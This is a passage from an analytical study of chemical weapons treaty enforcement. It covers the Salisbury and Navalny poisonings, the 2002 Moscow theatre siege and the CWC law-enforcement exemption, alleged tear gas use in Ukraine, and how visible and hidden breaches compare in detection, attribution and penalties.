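Hughes concluded that Russia was willing to accept that it would probably be blamed for the attack. He had considered whether the choice of weapon counted against Russian responsibility, because a state that wanted to stay hidden would hardly use one associated with its own laboratories. Professional agents could probably have hidden the state's role by staging an accident. The inquiry therefore thought the attack was most likely a public demonstration to people in Russia and abroad that the state would act decisively in its own interests.

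There is better evidence that Russia was willing to be blamed than that it wanted the attack to be noticed. Hughes also suggests that Russia may have thought Skripal was helping Western intelligence more than it had expected, and accepts that the motive may remain uncertain. The attackers may also have hoped there would be more doubt about who was responsible. In 2015 the Bulgarian arms dealer Emilian Gebrev fell seriously ill with signs of organophosphate poisoning, and investigators closed the case without finding a culprit. They reopened it only after Salisbury, and Bulgarian prosecutors later charged three Russians, including the man who travelled as Fedotov. If the GRU did poison Gebrev, its officers had seen one such attack go unsolved, though they had less reason to expect the same result in Salisbury, a few miles from the chemical weapons laboratory at Porton Down.

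Russia's denial was useful even if it persuaded few people, because it allowed Russia to refuse cooperation and gave friendly governments a reason not to take sides. Russia still had reason to care how strong the evidence was. In April 2018, while the OPCW was examining the Salisbury case, Dutch military intelligence caught GRU officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague and reported that they were trying to hack into the organisation's computers. The inquiry did not investigate this incident, but thought it might show that Russia wanted to know what evidence the OPCW had.

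Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, was killed even more publicly a year before Salisbury. On 13 February 2017, two women smeared VX on his face in a busy terminal at Kuala Lumpur airport, in view of security cameras, and he died on the way to hospital. Malaysian police announced eleven days later that the poison was VX. The women said men they knew had hired them for what they thought was a television prank.

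Several North Korean suspects had left Malaysia on the day of the attack. North Korea denied involvement and disputed that VX had killed him. In March 2019 Malaysian prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against one of the women, and the following month the other pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. No court has tried the suspected organisers. The cameras had recorded the attack, but they could not show who had ordered it. North Korea has not joined the CWC, so the OPCW could not demand an explanation from it as a member.

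### The attack on Navalny in 2020

Alexei Navalny, Putin's best-known opponent inside Russia, collapsed on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow on 20 August 2020. The plane made an emergency landing in Omsk, where he was admitted to hospital in a coma. After his family and supporters pressed for his transfer, he was flown to Berlin. On 2 September the German government said tests had found a Novichok, and in October OPCW laboratories confirmed a nerve agent of this type.

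The treaty's members had added Novichoks to Schedule 1 only that June, the first time they had extended the schedules. The variant found in Navalny's samples was not one of those added, but it was still illegal under the general purpose criterion.

Russia denied that anyone had poisoned Navalny. According to a Russian statement published by the OPCW (2021), tests in Omsk had found no cholinesterase inhibitors, the class of chemicals that includes nerve agents. That result is hard to reconcile with the findings of several foreign laboratories, and it leaves no good explanation for his sudden coma. But if Navalny had stayed in Omsk, the Russian result might have been the only one.

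Journalists did much of the work of identifying who poisoned Navalny. In December 2020 Bellingcat, The Insider and other outlets used phone and travel records to identify officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, who had followed him for years. The United States also concluded that FSB agents had poisoned him, as HSToday recounts. In 2021 two UN human rights experts held Russia responsible. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Russia had failed to investigate the case properly, but it did not decide who was to blame.

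The CWC's own procedure achieved much less. In October 2021, 45 members formally asked Russia to explain the poisoning within ten days (Quinn 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). Russia replied two days early and sent its own questions to Germany, France, Sweden and the OPCW's staff, according to the state news agency TASS (*Russia presents response on Navalny case to 45 countries' request*).

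Russia complained that it still did not have the formula of the poison. Germany answered that Russia had all the information it needed to open an investigation, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021). Russia had also asked the OPCW to help analyse the remaining samples jointly, but the two sides did not agree on terms. Meier and Kelle (2021) saw Russia's reply as a rejection of the least confrontational way to settle the dispute. The treaty set a deadline for a reply, but Russia could meet it without resolving the dispute.

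### Navalny's death in prison

Navalny returned to Russia in January 2021, and the authorities imprisoned him. He died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. Russia said he died of natural causes.

Almost exactly two years later, five European governments announced that national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from Navalny. The toxin comes from South American frogs and does not occur naturally in Russia. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) says that the toxin's presence was conclusively confirmed and that poisoning was "highly likely" to have caused his death. It blames Russia, which had the opportunity to poison Navalny while holding him in custody. Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) reports that someone had smuggled the samples out of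 Russia. The United States did not sign the statement, but its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he had no reason to question it.

The joint statement gives no measurements and does not explain who took the samples or how they reached the laboratories. Agreement between several laboratories is good evidence of what the samples contained, but it cannot show that nobody tampered with them beforehand. The tabun sample that Iran supplied in 1984 had the same weakness, although in that case UN specialists could also examine patients. The five governments cite reported symptoms, but the only people who saw Navalny in his last hours were prisoners, guards and medical staff under Russian control.

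If epibatidine did kill Navalny, the responsible state is much easier to name than it was in Salisbury, because only the Russian authorities could decide who reached him in his Arctic prison. Any outsider could have walked up to the front door in Salisbury. The individuals who gave Navalny the poison may be impossible to identify without access to the prison.

The same control made the killing much easier to hide. Authorities in Malaysia, the UK and Germany each publicly identified the poison within two weeks, because their own doctors or investigators could examine the victim. After Navalny's death Russia held the body, and the result from abroad became public only two years later. Meduza quotes a toxicologist who says that epibatidine breaks down slowly, which makes it easier to detect, but that helps only if someone independent can take a sample. Salisbury is therefore not representative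 of all such attacks. Whoever poisoned Navalny in prison could reasonably have hoped that the cause would never be proved, even though many people would suspect the Kremlin whatever the evidence.

### Does the CWC cover a frog toxin?

Russia called the accusation absurd. Its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, also argued that the organisation could not discuss epibatidine because toxins come under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, according to Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026).

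Tarabrin is right that the biological weapons treaty covers toxins, but wrong that this excludes them from the CWC. The CWC's definition of a toxic chemical applies whether a frog or a laboratory produced it. Its Schedule 1 has always listed two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The five governments accused Russia of violating both treaties.

The argument would still help Russia if it succeeded. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW, so moving the case there would take it away from the body best equipped to examine it.

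In March 2026 the same five governments used the CWC's clarification procedure again, this time through the Executive Council. OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) records Russia's reply, dated 13 March. Russia sent the OPCW's staff another note on 18 March, and the staff answered on 30 March, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. NV/ODG-809/26* (2026). The governments had told the OPCW that they doubted Russia had destroyed all its chemical weapons, but they asked questions rather than demanding a challenge inspection.

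### Scientists on the sanctions lists

In June 2026 the EU also imposed sanctions on 15 people and one organisation over Navalny's poisoning and death. The people included judges, prosecutors, security officers and medical staff, according to The Brussels Times' *EU escalates sanctions on Russia as oil shipping, drone makers, propaganda targeted* (2026).

On 3 July the EU Council added six scientists and researchers to its separate sanctions list for chemical weapons, bringing it to 31 people and six organisations (Eunews, *The EU Council imposes sanctions on six people involved in Navalny’s poisoning*, 2026). Those listed cannot enter the EU, and any assets they have there are frozen.

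The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/1542* (2026) gives the reasons. Four of the six worked at the Signal Scientific Centre, a Russian state institute, and had published articles on making epibatidine. A fifth, Mikhail Gutsalyuk, is a colonel at a military academy for chemical defence who had researched the subject with Signal's chemists. The sixth, Irina Derevyagina of GosNIIOKhT, had written two papers on the toxin's clinical applications and testing. The regulation concludes that each of them was "therefore involved in the development of epibatidine as a chemical weapon".

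Publishing research on epibatidine does not by itself show that the scientists were developing a weapon. Epibatidine is a powerful painkiller as well as a poison, and academic chemists in several countries have been making it since the 1990s in the hope of finding safer drugs. People running a secret weapons project would also have good reason not to publish. The case depends more on where these scientists worked. Several came from Russia's military chemical defence establishment, and GosNIIOKhT had developed the Novichoks. But military scientists may study toxins to protect against them, and the regulation does not connect any of the six to the poison in Navalny's samples.

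Three days later the UK imposed sanctions on seven people and two institutes, including Signal. The government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny* links some of them to research on Novichoks and others to epibatidine. The legal test was low, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) states only that there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" each of them.

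The papers were public before anyone accused the researchers of developing a weapon. On their own, the papers looked like ordinary chemistry or, at most, defensive research. They became evidence of a possible weapons programme only after laboratories reported the same toxin in samples from a dead man. Aum's chemical purchases similarly became much more suspicious once investigators identified sarin in Matsumoto.

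### Did the penalties change Russia's behaviour?

The response to the Salisbury attack was unusually broad. Within weeks the UK had expelled 23 Russian diplomats, whom it described as undeclared intelligence officers, and more than 20 allied countries followed. Together they expelled about 150 Russians, 60 of them from the United States. Russia expelled similar numbers in return. In October 2018 the EU created its sanctions list for chemical weapons.

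These measures did not stop the attack on Navalny in August 2020. The EU and the UK then imposed sanctions on senior Russian officials and on GosNIIOKhT, but if the five governments are right, Russia poisoned him again in 2024. Russian forces have also used riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. The EU has imposed sanctions for that too and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to Defence Industry Europe's *EU imposes sanctions on Russian military entities over use of chemical weapons*.

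In November 2023 Russia lost the vote to keep its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, the body that handles suspected violations. Russia had served there since the organisation began, so the loss was embarrassing, and it also meant Russia could no longer vote on the Council's decisions. But the result was not a penalty for the poisonings alone, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine almost two years earlier had turned many governments against it. Russia also remained a member of the OPCW, with a vote in the annual conference.

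The penalties may have had some hidden effect. No Novichok attack in a Western country has come to light since 2018, and both attacks on Navalny took place inside Russia. The expulsions probably made it harder for the GRU to operate in Europe, and the publicity made its officers easier to recognise. But Russia kept killing opponents abroad. In August 2019 a gunman shot a Chechen exile, Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, in a Berlin park, and a German court later found that Russian state authorities had ordered the murder.

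The individual penalties were also mild. Asset freezes and travel bans may have little effect on a scientist at a closed military institute who has no assets in the West and no plans to travel there. For Petrov, Boshirov and Fedotov, the main consequence is that they cannot safely travel to countries that might arrest them. The UK did not sanction the GRU as a whole until December 2025, more than seven years after Sturgess died. If Russia had already accepted in 2018 that other governments would blame it, as Hughes concluded, better detection was unlikely to deter it without much heavier penalties.

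## The Moscow theatre siege of 2002 and the exemption for law enforcement

In October 2002, Russian security forces released a gas in a Moscow theatre full of hostages, with the press outside. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia never denied using it, although it later denied using a nerve agent in Salisbury. Within four days of the release, a minister had roughly identified the chemical and claimed that the CWC did not prohibit it. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, but its members still disagree about what that permission covers.

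### The siege and the rescue

The fullest public account is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011). On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre during a musical, took more than 900 people hostage and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya. They planted explosives in the building, and 18 suicide bombers sat among the audience. Russian experts later calculated that setting off all the explosives at once would have killed or seriously injured most of the hostages in the auditorium.

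Early on 26 October, security forces pumped gas into the auditorium through the ventilation system. Some of the hostage-takers fired at the windows, apparently to let in air, but within about ten minutes most people in the hall were unconscious. Special forces then stormed the building and shot most of the suicide bombers where they lay. No bomb went off, and more than 730 hostages got out alive.

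The rescue services had prepared for an explosion or a gun battle. Hospitals had brought in extra surgeons, and heavy trucks stood ready to clear rubble. The trucks later blocked ambulances. Nobody had told the doctors about the gas. Moscow's chief anaesthesiologist, who had spent the siege checking that hospitals were ready, learned of it from the news. Doctors recognised the signs of opiate poisoning and gave naloxone, an antidote, but many witnesses said there was not enough of it.

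The mass evacuation began at least 80 minutes after the gas was released, although longer exposure made death more likely. Rescuers laid many of the unconscious on their backs, which put them at risk of choking. City buses, some with no medic on board, took victims to hospital. One hospital received 213 people within half an hour, while the hospital nearest the theatre, which had at least 300 free beds, admitted fewer than 90. About 60 of those who died showed no trace of medical treatment when they reached hospital.

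Russia's official experts found no "direct causal link" between the gas and 125 of the deaths, and pointed to poor health and the strain of captivity. The judges thought it "unthinkable" that so many people had died almost simultaneously of existing health problems, when none of them had died during three days without proper food or water.

### Identifying the gas

On 30 October the Russian health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, said the gas was a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller. He called fentanyl a non-lethal medical preparation but did not name the exact compound. The FSB withheld the formula even from the Russian investigators who asked for it.

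The best independent evidence comes from the British government laboratory that later identified the Novichok in Salisbury. It received clothes and blood from two British survivors two days after the siege ended, and Riches, Read and colleagues published the results in 2012 in *Analysis of Clothing and Urine from Moscow Theatre Siege Casualties*. The first tests found nothing, but a method about 50 times as sensitive found carfentanil and remifentanil on one survivor's shirt, less than five billionths of a gram in total. Vets use carfentanil to sedate large animals, and it has no approved use in people. Remifentanil is an anaesthetic for surgery. A third survivor's urine, taken five days after exposure, contained a substance that the body probably produces from carfentanil.

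This evidence is limited. The blood samples and a leather jacket contained no trace of either drug, the result from a jumper was unclear, and the chemists accepted that the urine test might not be definitive by itself. But they found both drugs again when they tested a fresh piece of the shirt, and there is no obvious reason other than the gas for an animal tranquilliser to be on a theatregoer's clothes. Russia also told the European Court that the gas was a mixture based on fentanyl derivatives.

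Riches and colleagues concluded that no chemical is likely to disable opponents reliably in such an operation without killing a substantial number of people. With both drugs, a dose only slightly above the effective one can stop a person's breathing, and nobody can control how much each person in a crowded hall inhales. In 2005, Russian forces reportedly used another narcotic agent to free two women from a shop in Nalchik, and both survived. But it is much easier to give two hostages an antidote promptly than to do the same for 900.

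### What the European Court decided

Sixty-four former hostages and relatives of victims took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. The judges considered separately whether each part of the operation had respected the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and did not apply the CWC.

The judges accepted the decision to storm the theatre, because the threat to the hostages was real and the talks had made little progress. They also accepted the use of gas. It was dangerous and became a primary cause of many deaths, but it made an explosion less likely and left the hostages "a high chance of survival" if the rescue worked. They therefore found that using the gas was not disproportionate.

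The Court did find that the rescue violated the right to life. The judges could understand why the FSB had kept the plan secret beforehand, but not why nobody had informed the doctors once the gas was in the hall. They found a further violation in the investigation. It included FSB officers, although the FSB had helped run the operation, and it questioned almost none of the people who planned or carried out the assault. Officials had also destroyed all the crisis staff's working papers. According to The Moscow Times, the Court ordered Russia to pay about 1.25 million euros.

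Russia thus lost the case but won on the point that matters most here. The Court never examined whether the gas was lawful under the CWC, so the judgment does not show that it was. Without the formula, the judges could not say whether the gas was a "conventional weapon" or which rules applied to it.

### The exemption word by word

Article II of the treaty, which the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) quotes, defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on life processes can cause death, "temporary incapacitation" or permanent harm. A gas meant only to put people to sleep is therefore a toxic chemical, even if it is called a medicine. Under the general purpose criterion, it needs a permitted purpose, and its "types and quantities" must fit that purpose.

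The treaty permits the use of toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" but does not define law enforcement. Ending a hostage crisis in the capital clearly qualifies, but a government might also apply the term to an army policing occupied land or fighting rebels. The word "domestic" doesn't rule out these uses, because it describes only riot control. The most serious problem is the word "including", which suggests that riot control is only one kind of law enforcement. The treaty does not list the other kinds or specify which chemicals the police may use for them.

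The treaty defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals outside its schedules that quickly irritate the senses or disable people, with effects that disappear soon after exposure ends. On the narrow reading of the exemption, these are the only chemicals that police may use as weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross took this position in 2013. A good argument for it is that the treaty requires states to declare which chemicals they hold for riot control but has no similar rule for stronger police chemicals. If the negotiators had meant to let police use a gas that can stop people breathing, they would hardly have required states to declare tear gas but not the more dangerous gas.

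On the broad reading, police may use toxic chemicals other than riot control agents, as long as the type and quantity suit the purpose. They still may not use sarin or any other Schedule 1 chemical, because a separate rule reserves those for research, medicine and protection. Supporters of this reading can argue that the negotiators would have written only "riot control" if they had meant only that. Some countries also execute prisoners by lethal injection, which is a form of law enforcement that uses a toxic chemical other than a riot control agent.

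The broad reading fits the wording better, but it does not by itself make the Moscow gas lawful. The gas was used to rescue the hostages and killed about one in seven of them, so it is doubtful that this type of chemical suited the purpose. Russia can answer that the bombs might have killed nearly everyone. Other governments could not properly test that defence while the formula and the dose were secret. No government is known to have used the CWC's procedures to challenge Russia over the siege.

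### How a police purpose can hide a weapons programme

The exemption also affects the stages before use. A large store of carfentanil prepared for use as an aerosol would normally be strong evidence of a weapons programme. Under the exemption, the owner can say the store is for freeing hostages, a lawful explanation that an inspector would struggle to disprove. The same explanation covers research on the effects of inhaling such drugs. It can also cover grenades and sprayers, since the treaty bans specially designed munitions only if they are meant for prohibited chemicals.

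The rules on declarations leave another gap. A state has to name its riot control agents but not the amounts it holds. The OPCW's scientific advisers say that drugs like carfentanil, which act mainly on the central nervous system, are not riot control agents. On the broad reading, a state could therefore hold an unscheduled drug of this kind for its police without declaring it.

Riches and colleagues found signs that the Russian armed forces had been interested in fentanyls before the siege. Russian military officers had published papers on the drugs since 2000. A 1994 book by a former director of a military chemical institute described how troops would collapse in an attack with painkilling drugs, and named carfentanil as one of the most active. The book doesn't prove that Russia had such a weapon, but it shows why other governments might distrust a claim that the research was only for the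 police.

The US State Department wrote in a compliance report that Iran and Russia were thought to be pursuing incapacitating chemicals for offensive purposes. A statement in the Lokmat Times article *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* says that countries should not be able to hide this work "under the guise of doing so for law enforcement". The headline is misleading, because the drugs are not nerve agents. The United States itself stockpiled an incapacitating agent called BZ during the Cold War and destroyed it only around 1990.

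### The decision of December 2021

On 1 December 2021, nineteen years after the siege, the treaty's members tried to settle part of the argument. Their annual conference decided that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The conference cited the scientific advisers' warning that such aerosols can have a very low safety margin. Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the effort, and OPCW (2021) lists 52 co-sponsors.

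The decision rules out police use of one class of chemicals as aerosols, which is how Russia had used them in Moscow. It does not limit the police to riot control agents or address injections, so it leaves open which of the two readings is correct. It also notes that munitions specifically designed to harm people with such aerosols would be chemical weapons. A government that accepts the decision can therefore no longer justify such munitions as police equipment.

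According to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021), 85 members voted in favour, 10 voted against and 33 abstained. The opponents were Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe. India, Pakistan, Indonesia and South Africa were among those that abstained. The supporters were a large majority of the members that voted for or against, but less than half of the treaty's membership.

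Russia objected mainly to the procedure. When the Executive Council voted on the text that March, Shulgin (2021) argued in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* that it was a disguised amendment to the treaty. Russia had made a similar complaint about the vote to name attackers in Syria. Supporters reply that the conference was interpreting words already in the treaty, since the types and quantities of a police chemical have always had to fit its purpose. That reply is fair, but an interpretation that a minority rejects is weaker than an amendment that every member has to accept.

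Alexander Shulgin, then Russia's envoy to the OPCW, also complained after the December vote that the decision did not say which chemicals it covered. He told TASS that there were about 10,000 such substances, many of them used in farming and medicine. This objection is weak because the decision concerns only aerosols for law enforcement, not farming or medicine. Shulgin also predicted that the decision would have no practical consequences.

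Even supporters disagreed about the decision's legal force. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) describes the decision as forbidding national police to use these chemicals as aerosols. South Korea also voted for it, but its delegate said that it "does not create any obligations", according to Quinn's summary of the session. *Treating People Like Roaches*, a post on the legal blog Law in Action, points out that the countries that voted against the decision may not feel bound by it.

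It is hard to tell whether the decision has changed what governments do. According to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*, the Moscow siege was still the only large-scale use of such aerosols, so the decision had no regular practice to stop. Nobody has publicly confirmed a comparable use since. The scientific advisers continue to review the subject, but the next general review of the treaty, in May 2023, ended without an agreed final document.

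Several groups alleged that Iran used poisonous chemicals on protesters during its crackdown in January 2026, according to *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from FDD, an American think tank that is strongly critical of Tehran. The allegations are unproven. If they are true, whether Iran acted legally would depend on the chemical. Tear gas would fall under the exemption, but an aerosol like the one used in Moscow would not, at least in the view of the 85 governments that voted for the decision. Iran voted against the decision, and it controls access to the places where anyone could take samples.

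### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

The treaty's ban on riot control agents as a method of warfare is much clearer. Tear gas rarely kills in the open, but it can drive soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire. Soldiers who smell gas also cannot be sure that it is only tear gas, so their side may respond with something worse. The ban clearly covers dropping tear gas on enemy trenches, but some other uses are disputed. The United States reserves the right to use riot control agents for some defensive purposes in war, such as rescuing downed pilots.

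Ukraine said that on 20 September 2024 a Russian drone dropped a gas grenade on Ukrainian troops near the village of Illinka in the Dnipropetrovsk region. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW arranged tests of samples from a trench there, and in November it reported that they contained CS, a common tear gas. It published a third such report in June 2025, about an incident that February. TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances* reports that two laboratories found CS in all the samples from that incident, which included soil, plants, and pieces of a grenade and a drone.

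Russia's mission to the OPCW replied that the treaty allows the organisation to give a member technical help, but not to conduct interviews or other investigative work as part of that help. It also complained that the OPCW had ignored Russian evidence against Ukraine. TASS stressed that only Ukraine had collected the samples. That is a weakness in the evidence, as it was at Khan Shaykhun, but it undermines the claim that Russia dropped the grenades more than the finding that they contained CS. The OPCW did not say who was responsible.

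The allegations about chloropicrin are more serious. Armies used this choking chemical in the First World War, and farmers now use it to treat soil. It is on Schedule 3, so it cannot be a riot control agent under the treaty's definition. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using it, and in July 2025 Dutch military intelligence said it had confirmed this. According to a news report reprinted in IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025), chloropicrin can kill at high concentrations in enclosed spaces. The Dutch also said that Russian troops were using gas to force Ukrainians out of dugouts so that drones or artillery could hit them. But this evidence comes from governments that support Ukraine, and the OPCW's reports on samples from the front have identified CS.

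Russia accuses Ukraine of the same thing. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian government's newspaper, reported that Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, said in July 2026 that Russia had given the OPCW evidence of chloropicrin grenades at Ukrainian positions in the Donetsk region. In November he told RIA Novosti (2026), a state news agency, that Russia regularly sends the organisation such material. Independent tests of those grenades would be stronger evidence than either side's statements.

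In November 2026 Ukraine blamed Russian troops for the Illinka attack, something the OPCW had not done. The OPCW published the results of Ukraine's investigation at Ukraine's request, according to Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform (2026). Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence up to its standards. This makes the report more credible, but Ukraine is at war with the country it accuses. Tarabrin claimed that the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. If the post matters to the attribution, Ukraine needs to answer him, but a fabricated post would not explain the CS in the soil.

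*Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) reports that Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect in a related series of attacks. In late November, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). No outside body could realistically check them one by one.

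A clear rule has therefore not stopped the use of tear gas in Ukraine, but it has changed how Russia defends itself. Its envoys dispute the evidence and the OPCW's mandate rather than argue that an army may lawfully use tear gas on soldiers in a trench. Other governments can cite a definite breach when they impose sanctions or demand that Russia stop. They had no agreed breach to cite after the theatre siege, although everyone knew who had released the gas and that it had killed more than a hundred people. Russia could admit using the gas and call it law enforcement, so the publicity did little to restrain it.

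## What the cases show together about visible and hidden breaches

The chemical weapons cases only partly support the idea that governments are more likely to obey a ban at the stages of a weapon's life that outsiders can see, because they expect breaches there to be discovered. Investigators usually confirmed attacks much sooner than hidden stocks, but they often took another year or more to name the attacker. Neither kind of breach reliably brought a heavy penalty.

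For attacks, both intervals in the table start with the attack, except for Iraq's attacks, where they start with Iran's first complaint to the UN. For hidden weapons, they start when production began or when the owner joined the CWC.

| Case | Stage | Time to detection | Time to attribution | Consequence | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's attacks on Iran | Use | 4 months | Over 2 years | UN condemnation; a few trials decades later | With the 1988 ceasefire |
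| Iraq's VX | Production | About 7 years | Same as detection | Existing sanctions continued | Yes, before inspectors knew of it |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Use | Under 4 weeks | No official finding | Threat of air strikes, then a disarmament deal | No |
| Kafr Zeita, 2016 | Use | Over 5 years | Over 9 years | None specific to this attack | No |
| Douma, 2018 | Use | 11 months | Almost 5 years | Air strikes within a week | No later attack attributed |
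| Syria's undeclared weapons | Stockpiling | Suspected within a year, found after 12 | Same as detection, though Russia urges caution | Loss of OPCW voting rights, after findings on attacks | When Assad fell |
| Aum's sarin | Production | Over a year | Same as detection | None until the raids of 1995 | With the raids |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Use | 6 days | About a year | Prison and executions | No, Tokyo followed |
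| Salisbury, 2018 | Use | Under 2 weeks | Weeks (UK government), over 7 years (inquiry) | About 150 expulsions; sanctions | No |
| Russia's undeclared Novichoks | Stockpiling | About 20 years | Same as detection | Sanctions, but only after attacks | Unknown |
| Navalny's death, 2024 | Use | 2 years | 2 years (five governments) | Sanctions on individuals | Unknown |
| Moscow theatre, 2002 | Use | 4 days | At once, as Russia admitted it | Court-ordered compensation | No confirmed repeat |
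| Tear gas at Illinka, 2024 | Use | 2 months | 2 years (Ukraine) | Sanctions over such attacks | No |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Five of the nine attacks took about two months or less to confirm, while all four hidden programmes took more than a year. But once outsiders had found a hidden programme, attribution usually took no further time, because it was generally clear who owned the weapons or the factory.

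How severely a breach was punished had little to do with how visible it was. Japan executed Aum's leaders, while Iraq's government faced only Security Council statements for attacks that killed far more people. Most breaches that clearly ended did so because of a ceasefire, a police raid or the fall of a government. The air strikes of April 2018 may have helped to end Syria's attacks, but no penalty under a treaty clearly ended a breach.

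### Gas in the Second World War

The best evidence for the claim comes from the Second World War, when international law restricted the use of chemical weapons but not how many a state could own. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* (2017) recounts that Germany and Britain both held vast stockpiles but hardly used them in Europe. The Allies kept some gas very close to the front in case Germany used it first. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The mustard killed dozens of people, and their doctors had not been told about it.

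This restraint did not extend to everyone. Japan used gas against Chinese troops, who could not retaliate in kind, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers. European powers had stayed silent when Spain used mustard gas in Morocco in the 1920s, according to War on the Rocks, an American security magazine. The League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935 for invading Ethiopia, not for using gas there, and lifted them the following year.

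The armies that held back from using gas in Europe faced enemies who also had it. A British or German unit under gas attack would have known at once what was happening and who was responsible, and its side could have retaliated within days. Visibility mattered because the victims could punish the attacker without waiting for investigators or a vote.

But the war cannot show that bans work better on visible stages than on hidden ones, because only use was banned. The arsenals that the CWC now forbids also helped enforce the ban on use.

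### Open attacks and declared stockpiles

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from Iraq and Syria, which both used chemical weapons openly for years. *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, cites at least 336 documented chemical attacks in Syria. Official investigators have named a culprit for 13, or about one in 26. The count of 336 rests on a looser standard of proof, but even if half of those reports were wrong, most attacks would still have no official culprit.

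The ban on possession had its greatest success with stockpiles, which governments can often hide. On 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, which was also the last from any stockpile that a CWC member had declared. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed under its supervision since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes. For comparison, armies used about 124,000 tonnes of chemical agents in the First World War, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2018). The *Fact Sheet* lists eight members that declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States.

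Destroying the weapons took far longer than planned. The treaty set a deadline of 2007, with a possible five-year extension, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Slow destruction is still much better than none, because a government that has destroyed its weapons cannot take them out of storage in the next crisis.

This achievement is weaker evidence about hidden breaches than the tonnage suggests. The two largest owners had begun to give up their weapons before the treaty existed. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stockpiles. The total also covers only declared weapons, and Syria and Russia had kept others undeclared.

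Still, these declarations changed what outsiders could see. Inspectors admitted to a declared bunker can count the shells and watch workers destroy them. A treaty can therefore make visible a stage that would otherwise stay hidden, at least in countries that cooperate.

CSIS notes that large, old-style military programmes have mostly disappeared, apart from North Korea's. It warns that a modern programme may not need a large factory, because a small laboratory inside an ordinary chemical plant could be enough for assassinations or limited attacks, especially if its owner can increase production quickly. The ban on possession has therefore worked best against large arsenals, which were the hardest to hide.

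### The breaches nobody has found

Nobody can calculate how often states break the ban on possessing chemical weapons, because a state that hides its weapons successfully never appears in the figures. That rate therefore can't be compared with how often states break the ban on use. Suppose that investigators know of five hidden programmes. There have been ten in total if investigators find half of them, or fifty if they find one in ten, and nobody can tell from the five known cases which estimate is right.

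The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Much of the evidence about Russia's and Syria's undeclared weapons came from attacks, so the owners who have been caught are disproportionately those who used their weapons. These cases therefore don't show that most hidden stockpiles lead to attacks.

The detection times in the table have the same problem, because they come only from programmes that somebody eventually found. Any programme that has stayed hidden since the 1990s has already lasted longer than Syria's 12 years or Russia's 20, so an average of the known cases would be too short.

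Counting suspected breaches as well as proven ones would not solve the problem, because some suspicions are false. In 2003, a list of suspected breaches would have included an Iraqi stockpile that no longer existed.

The record of attacks is also incomplete, because a poisoning can go unrecognised, as Aum's VX murder in Osaka did at first. The ban's greatest successes would be attacks that governments planned and then abandoned because of it, but these leave almost no trace, so no one knows how many there were.

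Countries where a government has fallen provide somewhat better evidence, because outsiders or new rulers could search without the old government's permission. In Iraq after 2003, searchers found old munitions but no active programme. In Libya, the authorities that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 reported mustard shells that his government had left off its declaration. In Syria, inspectors found the undeclared bombs and rockets in 2026. So two of the three governments were still hiding chemical weapons when they fell. That is worrying, but these were dictatorships that other states already distrusted, hardly typical of the treaty's 193 members.

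### A simple model of the penalty

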